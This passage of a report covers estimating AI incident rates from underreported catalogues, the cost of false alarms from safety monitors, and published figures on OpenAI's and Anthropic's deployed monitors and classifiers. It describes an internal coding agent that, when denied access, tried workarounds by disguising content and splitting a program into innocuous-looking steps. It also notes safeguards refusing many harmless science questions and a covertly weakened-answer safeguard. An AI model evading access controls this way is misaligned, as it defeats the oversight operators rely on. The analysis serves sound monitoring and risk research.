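Suppose a catalogue holds 3 cases of AI assistants leaking passwords, and people ran 10 million sessions in which a leak could have happened. The analyst knows little beforehand, so uses the common choice of a = 0.5 and b = 0. If a tenth of incidents reach the catalogue, the 10 million sessions count as 1 million fully reported ones, and the mean is 3.5 / 1 = 3.5 leaks per million sessions. If only a hundredth reach it, the sessions count as 0.1 million, and the mean is 3.5 / 0.1 = 35 per million.

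With only three cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% range is about 0.8 to 8 per million at the higher reporting share and 8 to 80 per million at the lower one. These ranges meet only at about 8 per million, so an analyst who picks the wrong reporting share could report a range that excludes the true rate.

More records would narrow the range for each value of r but would not show which value is right. With 300 cases in a billion sessions, the range is 2.7 to 3.4 per million if r = 0.1 and 27 to 34 per million if r = 0.01, still a factor of ten apart. The count depends only on r multiplied by λ, so a common harm that people rarely report can produce the same count as a rare harm that they often report. Telling them apart requires outside evidence about reporting.

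An example in the Delegation Risk Framework guide shows how easily an analyst can overlook the uncertainty from unreported incidents. The guide divides 50 chatbot incidents over two years by 10,000 chatbots in use, giving a rate of 0.25% per chatbot per year, with a range of 0.19% to 0.33%. It then advises multiplying by 5 to 20 to allow for unreported incidents, which gives 1.25% to 5%, entirely above the first range. The first range covers only chance variation in the count, which is the smaller source of uncertainty.

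Giving r a range of plausible values is better than choosing one. The guide does this in another example, with a reporting share centred on 10%. It estimates that 50 recorded incidents mean about 500 real ones, with a small chance of far more. The average under its own assumptions is higher, at 550, because a reporting share of 5% doubles the estimate while one of 15% reduces it by only a third. The guide doesn't cite a source for the 10%, so the example only illustrates the method.

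The formula also assumes that incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. Neither was true of Discord's mistaken bans, which all came from one bug, so an analyst would have to decide whether to estimate the rate of bugs or of wrongly banned users. An operator who uses the rate to set a monitor's alerts should repeat the calculation with every plausible value of r.

### Harms with no recorded case

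The formula still works when k is zero. If the catalogue held no cases in the password example, the mean would be 0.5 per million sessions for r = 0.1 and 5 per million for r = 0.01, which is higher than the 3.5 per million estimated from three cases with better reporting. A harm with no recorded cases can therefore deserve a higher estimate than one with several, if people are much less likely to report it.

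A simpler calculation gives an upper bound on the incident rate per session, λ. If a catalogue records a fraction r of incidents, the chance of seeing no records after E sessions is e^(−rEλ), which falls to 5% when rEλ is about 3. With no recorded cases in 10 million sessions, an analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3 / (rE). That bound is 0.3 incidents per million sessions if the catalogue would have recorded every incident, 3 per million if it would have recorded a tenth of them, and 30 per million if it would have recorded a hundredth.

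An absence of cases is more informative when a harm is impossible to miss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. For a large attack the reporting share is close to 1, but the bound may still be loose. By the same calculation, twenty years without a given kind of attack would show that the rate is probably below 3 / 20, or 15% a year, which is not very reassuring for a disaster that could kill many people.

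If nobody has used a system yet, or nobody would recognise the harm, rE is zero. The absence of cases is then no evidence either way, so the posterior equals the prior and the estimate must come from another source. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that, because many AI risks have no precedent, first estimates must rely heavily on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

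Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. Discussion can reveal a mistake or bring up a fact that one expert had missed. But if all the experts share a wrong assumption, their estimates may move closer together without becoming more accurate.

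The rate formula can combine experts' estimates with recorded cases. In another invented example, experts expect 2 password leaks per million sessions, and the analyst gives their estimate the same weight as 1 million fully reported sessions, so the prior is Gamma(2, 1). Three recorded cases with r = 0.1 raise the mean from 2 to 5 / 2 = 2.5 per million. With r = 0.01, the mean rises to 5 / 1.1, or about 4.5, compared with 35 from the records alone.

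The analyst should investigate before using the average of 4.5, because under these assumptions there was only about a 0.3% chance of seeing three or more records. Either the experts' figure is too low, the reporting share is higher than 1%, or something very unlikely has happened. A few cases can therefore show that a prior is wrong, although they cannot determine the rate.

### Risk models built on past incidents

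Murray and Barrett work at SaferAI, a research organisation that has published some of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on AI risks. In its first large application, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

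SaferAI's team first estimates these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. It bases this baseline on historical rates and case studies from government agencies, the police, security companies and the media. A cybersecurity expert then reviews each model. To test this review, the team gave one expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

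Past cases help these models most with choosing which attack paths to model and identifying the steps in each. The team's criteria for choosing attacks include historical prevalence. The team uses MITRE's ATT&CK for the steps and assumes that an attack succeeds only if every included step does.

The numbers are much harder to find. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about attacks that succeeded, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Murray and colleagues also need data on failed attempts to calculate success rates. They found that sources often gave very different values for the same statistic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on cyber risk, especially on rare but costly events.

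The team then uses benchmarks, rather than AI incident reports, to estimate how much AI changes each factor. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that incident reports are too scarce for robust statistics and may not describe how new models behave. The team might show an expert the hardest hacking task an AI model can reliably complete and ask how likely a criminal group with that model is to get into a small company's network. The answers link test scores to risk, so the team can update the estimate when a new model achieves a higher score.

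The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, because that alone required 50 estimates from each expert. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the AI estimates for the other eight. On the ransomware scenario, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When multiplied together, these differences could make the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the language models'.

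The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the models' ranges being narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. The narrower ranges are a flaw in the method rather than evidence about attackers. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and consider comparisons between risks more useful.

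A comparison can be accurate even when its baseline is wrong. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the harm triples to $30 million. If there are actually 100 groups, both totals are five times too low, but the harm still triples. The estimate would therefore mislead a regulator about whether losses with AI will exceed $50 million, but it would still give the correct factor by which AI multiplies losses.

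This advantage disappears when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If nobody has ever tried, no multiplier can raise the number of attempts above zero, so someone has to choose an absolute number without past data.

Even a large collection of incidents has to be combined with judgement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that used more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks to select representative attacks. Experts then identified the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps required. The incidents mainly supplied the attack paths, and most of the numbers came from experts and tests.

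### When systems change

Cases involving older AI systems may be a poor guide to newer ones. Murray and colleagues make this point about incident reports, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past data quickly become obsolete. The Agent Incident Registry has a single record from 2022, and a prior based on that year's agent incidents would have been almost useless by 2026.

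Old incidents are a much better guide to how a failure can happen than to how often it will. A newer coding agent may be less likely to misunderstand an instruction, but if it has the same access to a live database, it can still delete the data. Removing that access protects the database from both the older and newer agents. The steps can change more, because a more capable agent might find another way in. An old case therefore shows one route without ruling out others.

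An analyst can make a frequency estimate depend less on old data by counting each old case and each old session as less than one. In the first password example, with r = 0.1, counting each as half gives a posterior of Gamma(0.5 + 1.5, 0.5), with a mean of 4 per million and a range of about 0.5 to 11, instead of 0.8 to 8. The wider range reflects doubt about whether the old data still apply, but the calculation cannot show whether new systems are safer or more dangerous.

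SaferAI tries to supply that direction with benchmarks. It estimates AI's effect separately from the historical baseline, so a critic can accept one and reject the other. Experts still have to judge how test scores relate to real attacks, and none of them has seen the future systems whose effects they are estimating. When real cases involving those systems appear, analysts can check the predictions against them. For example, a prediction that losses will rise tenfold would look doubtful if recorded losses stayed flat while reporting remained stable.

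None of this helps with a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, and Murray and colleagues concede that their approach cannot model one. A catalogue cannot predict such an attack either, but after the first case it can alert other companies with the same weakness, as United's warning might have done for TWA in 1974.

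## Calculating what a false alarm costs

Suppose a monitor flags a session in which an AI assistant may be about to leak a password. If the operator acts and the session was harmless, it loses C_F, the cost of interfering for nothing. If it does nothing and the session was harmful, it loses C_M, the loss that acting would have averted. Let p be the probability that the flagged session is harmful. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

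p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting, given as the probability that the alert is real. If an unnecessary intervention costs $10 and a leak costs $990, the threshold is 1%. The operator should therefore act even on an alert that is 98% likely to be false, because the remaining 2% chance of a leak is above the threshold.

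Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. He pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a person's threshold for acting also shows how bad they consider a miss relative to a false alarm. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. A safety team whose threshold for investigating an alert is a 1% chance that it is real is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even if the team has never discussed that number.

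Elkan also warned that people often measure the costs against different baselines. In his card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 payment, C_F is $40 (the annoyance plus the lost fee) and C_M is $1,020 (the stolen money plus the missed $20 gain), so the threshold is 3.8%. A bank that counted only the annoyance and the stolen $1,000 would get 2%, and would refuse too many legitimate payments.

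C_M is easy to overstate because it covers only the loss that acting would prevent. If the password has already left the system when the alert goes off, blocking the session prevents very little of that loss.

### How the response changes the cost

The same false alarm can cost a fraction of a cent or halt a business, depending on how the operator responds. The table uses invented costs and assumes that a harmful session would cost $20,000 and that any response except logging would prevent the entire loss. Fallback means sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

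| Response | What a false alarm costs | Invented cost | Act if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage and some of the user's privacy | $0.01 | No threshold, since logging alone averts nothing |
| Human review | A reviewer's time | $50 | 0.25% |
| Fallback | A poorer answer | $1 | 0.005% |
| Blocking | The user's task, and perhaps the customer | $20 | 0.1% |
| Shutdown | Everyone's work until the system restarts | $50,000 | 71% |

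For human review, the threshold is the cost of the review divided by the loss, because the operator pays the reviewer whether or not the alert is real.

Nobody appears to have published cost estimates for all five responses. One difficulty is that the costs fall on different people. The operator pays for reviews, but a blocked user bears most of the loss from a mistaken block. An operator that counts only its own expenses will therefore block too readily.

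The response to a flag also determines what the operator should count. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, on AI agents that sometimes gave in and leaked information. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the share of calls flagged determines the reviewer's workload. If a flag halts the agent, the operator needs the share of whole episodes halted, which can't be calculated from the rate per call because flags cluster in the same episodes. A threshold that flagged 5% of harmless control calls caught most of the leaking calls. A stricter threshold, suited to halting agents, caught only 26% of leaking episodes by their first leak. An operator that chooses a drastic response will usually have to accept more misses.

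### Why most alerts about rare harms are false

Axelsson (1999) first described this problem for computer monitoring in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The underlying statistics were already familiar from medicine. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive outnumber the sick.

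Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million were suspicious. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records would mean that only about two-thirds of its alarms were real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% mattered much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, it reduced the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

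He acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions and called for measurements to replace them. AI monitors also lack such measurements. *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for rogue AI agents, reports that about 60% of the best detector's alerts were correct and describes the conditions as realistic. But 8.1% of the test cases were rogue. If only 3.5 sessions in a million were harmful, the same detector, with its 5.6% false-alarm rate, would raise about 16,800 alerts for each correct one.

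A false-alarm rate measured per step can also understate the chance of a false alarm over a whole task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% rate per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty if the errors are independent. If errors tend to occur together, the total is lower, but it cannot fall below 5%. Comparing two monitors therefore requires knowing whether their rates refer to steps, requests or whole sessions.

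### One million sessions

In the password example from the previous section, three recorded leaks in 10 million sessions gave an estimate of 3.5 leaks per million sessions if a tenth of leaks reach the catalogue, and 35 per million if a hundredth do. To see how this range affects a budget, suppose the operator runs a monitor on one million sessions. The monitor catches 90% of leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless sessions, and each alert costs $50 to review.

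| | 3.5 leaks per million | 35 leaks per million |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught | 3.15 | 31.5 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.3% | 3% |
| Total cost of reviews | About $50,200 | About $51,600 |
| Cost per leak caught | About $15,900 | About $1,640 |

The cost per catch is the cost of one review divided by the precision. It is also the break-even loss, because the reviews pay for themselves only if catching a leak averts at least that much. If a leak costs $10,000, the reviews lose about $18,700 per million sessions at the lower rate and save about $263,000 at the higher one. Both columns use the same monitor, reviewers and catalogue and differ only in the assumed reporting share, which determines whether the reviews are worth doing.

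A tenfold change in the leak rate changes the break-even loss by almost as much, a factor of 9.7, because false alarms make up nearly all of the reviewers' work and their number hardly depends on how many leaks there are. Chance variation in the three cases widens the range further. The 95% ranges in the previous section ran from 0.8 to 80 leaks per million across the two reporting shares, which puts the break-even loss between about $740 and nearly $70,000.

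At 3.5 leaks per million, halving the monitor's false-alarm rate would reduce the cost per catch to about $8,000, while perfect sensitivity would reduce it only to $14,300. If the 0.1% false-alarm rate applied to each of 20 independent steps in a session, the cost per catch would rise to about $315,000. The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every real leak in time. If they recognised only half, the cost per leak prevented would double.

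A catalogue can sometimes show that reviewing alerts is worthwhile even when the share of incidents reported is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that a database count is probably a reasonable lower bound for most of them. Three leaks in 10 million sessions would then mean a rate of at least 0.3 per million and a cost of at most about $185,000 per leak caught. If a leak costs $1 million, reviewing the alerts is worthwhile even if the catalogue includes every leak. However, three leaks could still overstate the underlying rate by chance. The count also cannot show that reviews waste money, because it sets no upper limit on the number of leaks.

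### Which numbers a catalogue supplies

| Input | Does a catalogue supply it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful sessions | A count of cases, without exposure or reporting share | Usage records and studies of reporting |
| Severity of misses | Partly | Insurance claims, court awards, post-incident reviews |
| Severity of harmful false alarms | Partly | Appeals and complaints |
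| Events a safeguard caught | Almost never | The monitor's logs |
| Ordinary false alarms | Almost never | The monitor's logs, with reviewers' verdicts |
| Correct silences | Almost never | Session totals and checks on unflagged sessions |
| Cost of each response | No | Staff time, lost sales, surveys of users |

Catalogues differ in how they describe severity. According to a comparison by Kumar and colleagues, the OECD's monitor and the MIT tracker both record severity, while the AI Incident Database records harms and leaves detailed classifications optional. An operator would still have to decide how much money a severity score of 3 out of 5 represents, and MIT's two reviewers often disagreed about which score an incident deserved.

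An incident catalogue records only the worst false alarms, such as the unjustified account suspensions that Atherton and McGregor allow as incidents. An operator that averaged the costs in these records would greatly overestimate the cost of a typical false alarm, just as someone who studied only fatal crashes would overestimate the cost of a typical car accident.

The inclusion rules exclude nearly all the remaining events, so the operator needs its own logs. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) similarly recommend near-miss logs, which record failures caught before they took effect, to help estimate how often AI systems fail. They also recommend partnerships that give researchers access to companies' private audit data for this purpose.

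An operator can use logs to count false alerts if reviewers record a verdict on each alert, but logs are much less useful for finding misses. In the example, the monitor misses about one leak in three million sessions at the lower rate, so a reviewer who checked 10,000 random unflagged sessions would almost certainly find none. The operator has to measure sensitivity by planting test cases and counting how many the monitor catches, though real leaks may be harder to spot.

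These tests need to use the threshold at which the monitor will run. One of Gao's monitors for AI agents scored 0.92 on a common measure of how well a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Gao set it to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two others, set for 10%, raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases. Gao shows that certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% or less with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, certifying the 0.1% rate in the example would take about 3,000. A busy operator could collect that many in a day, but few public test sets are large enough.

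### Published calculations for AI monitors

No published study appears to use catalogue records to calculate the cost of a false alarm from an AI safety monitor. Much of the research on monitors goes no further than error rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines the risks of false alarms and missed detections but does not assign a cost to either. Gao gives a formula that subtracts the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor from the benefit of correct detections, but does not measure the costs of mistaken reviews or blocks.

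Some studies avoid prices by calculating how many false alarms a miss would have to be worth to justify a change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looked at language models that check other systems' work. Giving the checker a detailed record of how the work was done cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so providing the record is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

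That factor of 15 depends on half the items being flawed. If only 1% were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to cost about 1,500 times as much as a false alarm. *The More the Better?* (2026) shows the same dependence in AI systems that look for defects in financial memos. It compared a single AI agent with a team of agents, and the team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. At the defect rate in the test memos, the team was worth using when the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm exceeded a break-even value, which the study puts between 0.4 and 1.3. When 1% to 5% of the places checked had defects, the break-even ratio was roughly 10 to 60 times higher. At 2%, the team was never the cheapest of the five arrangements tested, even when a miss cost 200 times as much as a false alarm.

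Srivastava and Sah use dollars in an invented example about a lender that processes 1,000 applications a month. Human oversight costs $100,000 and reduces expected losses from $1,275,000 to $225,000, for a net benefit of $950,000. But the calculation includes no cost for sound applications that reviewers delay or wrongly reject. The benefit would disappear if oversight cost the 970 sound applicants an average of about $980 each. A short delay may be unlikely to cost an applicant that much, but a wrongly refused business loan could easily cost more.

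The closest published calculation for AI agents is in Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which tested an automated guard on 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying software. The guard gives each action a risk score and either allows it or sends it to a person. Turan assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. Sending almost every action to a person had the lowest cost.

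Turan acknowledges that he chose the 50-to-1 ratio and that a smaller one could change the result. The choice of actions matters at least as much. He deliberately picked hard cases, and by his own labels 83 of the 125 were dangerous. With these costs, an action is worth stopping if the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%, and a quarter of the actions in his set should have been blocked. In the password example with 3.5 leaks per million, only 0.3% of alerts are real, so under the same ratio the operator should ignore all of them.

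### Do catastrophic stakes justify any number of false alarms?

As C_M grows, the threshold for acting falls towards zero. If a missed attack would cost $10 billion, a $50 review is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above one in 200 million. By this argument, a company guarding against a catastrophe should accept any number of false alarms, and perhaps have people read every session.

The arithmetic is correct as long as C_F stays at $50, but reviewers' time is limited. At ten minutes each, reading a million sessions would take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 80 people. A company with fewer reviewers would have to skim most sessions or leave them unread. Either way, reviewers busy with harmless sessions could miss a real attack.

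Turan simulated the second possibility. In the simulation, reviewers make no mistakes until they reach their capacity, a set number of reviews. They then become two percentage points less reliable with each further review, until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. The best share to send was 64% of actions, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best share rose to 72%, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

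Turan says this pattern follows from his assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people, whose behaviour the next section covers. The simulation does show that the argument from stakes is wrong to treat C_F and C_M as independent. If false alarms make reviewers less careful, each one raises the chance of missing a catastrophe, and that part of its cost grows with the stakes.

Suppose each extra false alarm lowers the chance of recognising a real attack by 0.01 percentage points, and the reviewers receive about three real alerts per million sessions. One more false alarm then costs $50 plus about 0.03% of the loss from an attack, which is about $3 million for a $10 billion attack. As the loss grows, the threshold for review levels off at about 0.03% instead of falling to zero. The monitor's alerts, of which 0.3% are real, would still be worth reviewing, but sessions picked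 at random would not.

Limited attention constrains only responses that need people, and a company can hire more reviewers. An automatic fallback doesn't use reviewers' attention, so very high stakes are a good reason to set a low threshold for it. They are a weaker reason to shut down a system that a hospital depends on, since a false alarm could then lead to deaths too. Treating false alarms as harmless also makes the monitor pointless. Elkan notes that if wrongly flagging a case is no worse than correctly leaving it alone, the best policy is to flag everything.

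*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on how long to wait before responding, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. An AI company could use the wait to run a second automated check. If that check were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 74% of the sessions flagged by both would be real leaks, even at 3.5 leaks per million sessions. In practice, two similar monitors will often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Discarding every alert that the second check rejects would also lower the share of leaks caught from 90% to 81%, a serious loss if each miss could be a catastrophe. The company could avoid that loss by using the second check only to decide which alerts people read soonest.

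## False alarms recorded in deployed systems

The password example in the previous section used an invented monitor. Real monitors produce the numbers missing from that example every day, but their operators rarely publish them. In 2026, OpenAI released some figures about the coding agents its own staff use, and Anthropic released some about a model it sells to the public. Neither company published both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate.

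### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. These agents can access some company systems and read the code behind their own safeguards, and in some cases they can try to change that code. Within 30 minutes of the end of each session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking checks the agent's full session, including its written reasoning and the commands it ran. It gives suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people review them.

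*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had run its monitor for internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden aim of its own.

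Tarre gives no false-alarm rate, but his figures imply an upper limit. "Tens of millions" should mean at least 20 million. Even if every moderate alert was false, the rate would be at most one false alarm in 20,000 sessions, or 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the password example. This limit assumes that OpenAI counts conversations and sessions in roughly the same way, and it excludes any lower-severity alerts, which Tarre does not count.

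The precision of the alerts could be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. When a staff member stages an attack to test the monitor and the monitor flags it, the alert is correct but doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from such tests, and reviewers upheld 100 of the other 400. Precision would be 70% over all the alerts and 25% over those from real work. An operator needs the second figure to judge how often its reviewers will face false alarms.

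A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. At the $50 per review assumed earlier, reading them would cost about $50,000. OpenAI could probably afford a much more sensitive monitor at this severity level, since ten times as many alerts would cost only $500,000.

One of the alerts shows that it can be hard to classify an alarm as true or false. An agent got the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a program in small pieces so that no single step looked wrong. It eventually switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A reviewer checking only for damage might call this a false alarm, while one checking for attempts to evade a control would call it correct.

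The alert was useful either way, because it led OpenAI to discover that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour, and to rewrite them. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. An operator using the cost formula in the previous section would miss this benefit by counting only the loss averted in the flagged session. That loss is often small when a monitor reads sessions only after they end.

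### Why staff reports do not reveal the miss rate

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but a monitor could flag all of these and still miss most of the misbehaviour.

Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 sessions, obviously in 40 and subtly in 60. Employees reported ten of the obvious cases. The monitor flagged all 40 obvious cases and six of the subtle ones. It therefore caught all ten cases that employees reported and 36 that they did not, but it missed the other 54.

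The comparison does not measure misses properly because employees' reports are not a random sample of all misbehaviour. Employees tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, such as a deleted file or a strange message, which a monitor is also likely to detect. They are least likely to report an agent that conceals its misbehaviour well, which is also the hardest case for the monitor. If the reports were a random sample, 20 reports with no misses would let OpenAI be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 14% of cases.

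Tarre reports that OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted tests. Its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

The absence of top-severity alerts has the same weakness. The earlier formula for harms with no recorded case applies here, with the monitor's sensitivity in place of the reporting share. If the monitor would catch every case of coherent scheming, finding none in 20 million sessions means the rate is probably below 0.15 per million. If it would catch one in ten, the bound is 1.5 per million. No sensitivity figure is safe to assume, because a scheming model would have a reason to conceal its actions, and the monitor is itself an OpenAI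 model that might share some of the scheming model's blind spots. The five months also ended before the 2026 intrusions by AI agents that the next section covers.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic's figures come from a public product, where false alarms affect customers. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model it considered capable enough in biology and hacking to be dangerous if misused. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened when a classifier flagged a request as suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

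Anthropic chose to have many false alarms. Its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the safeguards, because a jailbreak that slightly moves the boundary of what is blocked may unlock only harmless requests.

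Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Anthropic was therefore weighing false alarms against both missed misuse and a delay that would have kept the model from all users, including those who never ask about biology.

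At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share of requests flagged could be much lower, because a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and a flagged session had one flagged request, fewer than 0.25% of requests would be flagged. The session figure also includes correct alerts, so the share of sessions with a false alarm can be no higher.

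False alarms were spread unevenly across users, which the average does not show. A biology student would see them often, though a novelist might never see one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted its refusals as failures. The safeguards must have stopped the model on roughly two-fifths of the questions, even though none came from anyone planning an attack.

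The same article contains a rare measurement of how fallbacks affect performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those on which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Its combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks involved a fallback. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, a fallback lowered the chance of success by about five percentage points, but they may not have been, because the safeguards pick out particular subjects. Still, the comparison supports Anthropic's view that an answer from an older model is much better than no answer.

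A fallback can weaken more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. After that, the same request may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a false alarm.

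Anthropic also charges some users for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers stop before the model has produced any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. Anthropic says it charges for the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. The company has evidently measured these rates well enough to rank them, but the help page does not give them.

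### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard. When a classifier detected work on the most advanced AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety and testing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers found the passage within hours and accused the company of secret sabotage. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

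Anthropic apologised within two days and replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) dates the change to 11 June. From then on, flagged requests went to an Opus model, as they did for biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic had hidden the safeguard partly to avoid false alarms. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and ship quickly "with very few false positives". When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

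The claim of very few false positives is hard to check. The 0.03% figure is not an error rate, because it includes every request the safeguard would affect, correctly or not, or about 300 in a million. Hiding the safeguard also removed one of the best ways to find its errors, since users cannot complain about a false alarm they don't know about. A student who got a poor answer about training infrastructure would probably have blamed the model or the question. No incident catalogue that relies on news or user reports could have recorded such a case.

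When a false alarm is hidden, a user who gets a weakened answer may also build on it, because no notice prompts them to rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Once people know this can happen, they have reason to doubt even answers that no safeguard changed. Only 0.03% of traffic was involved, but the critics Goldman quotes included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Multiplying 300 requests in a million by the harm from one weaker answer would have produced a trivial estimate that left out most of the harm.

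### A bypass and a suspension

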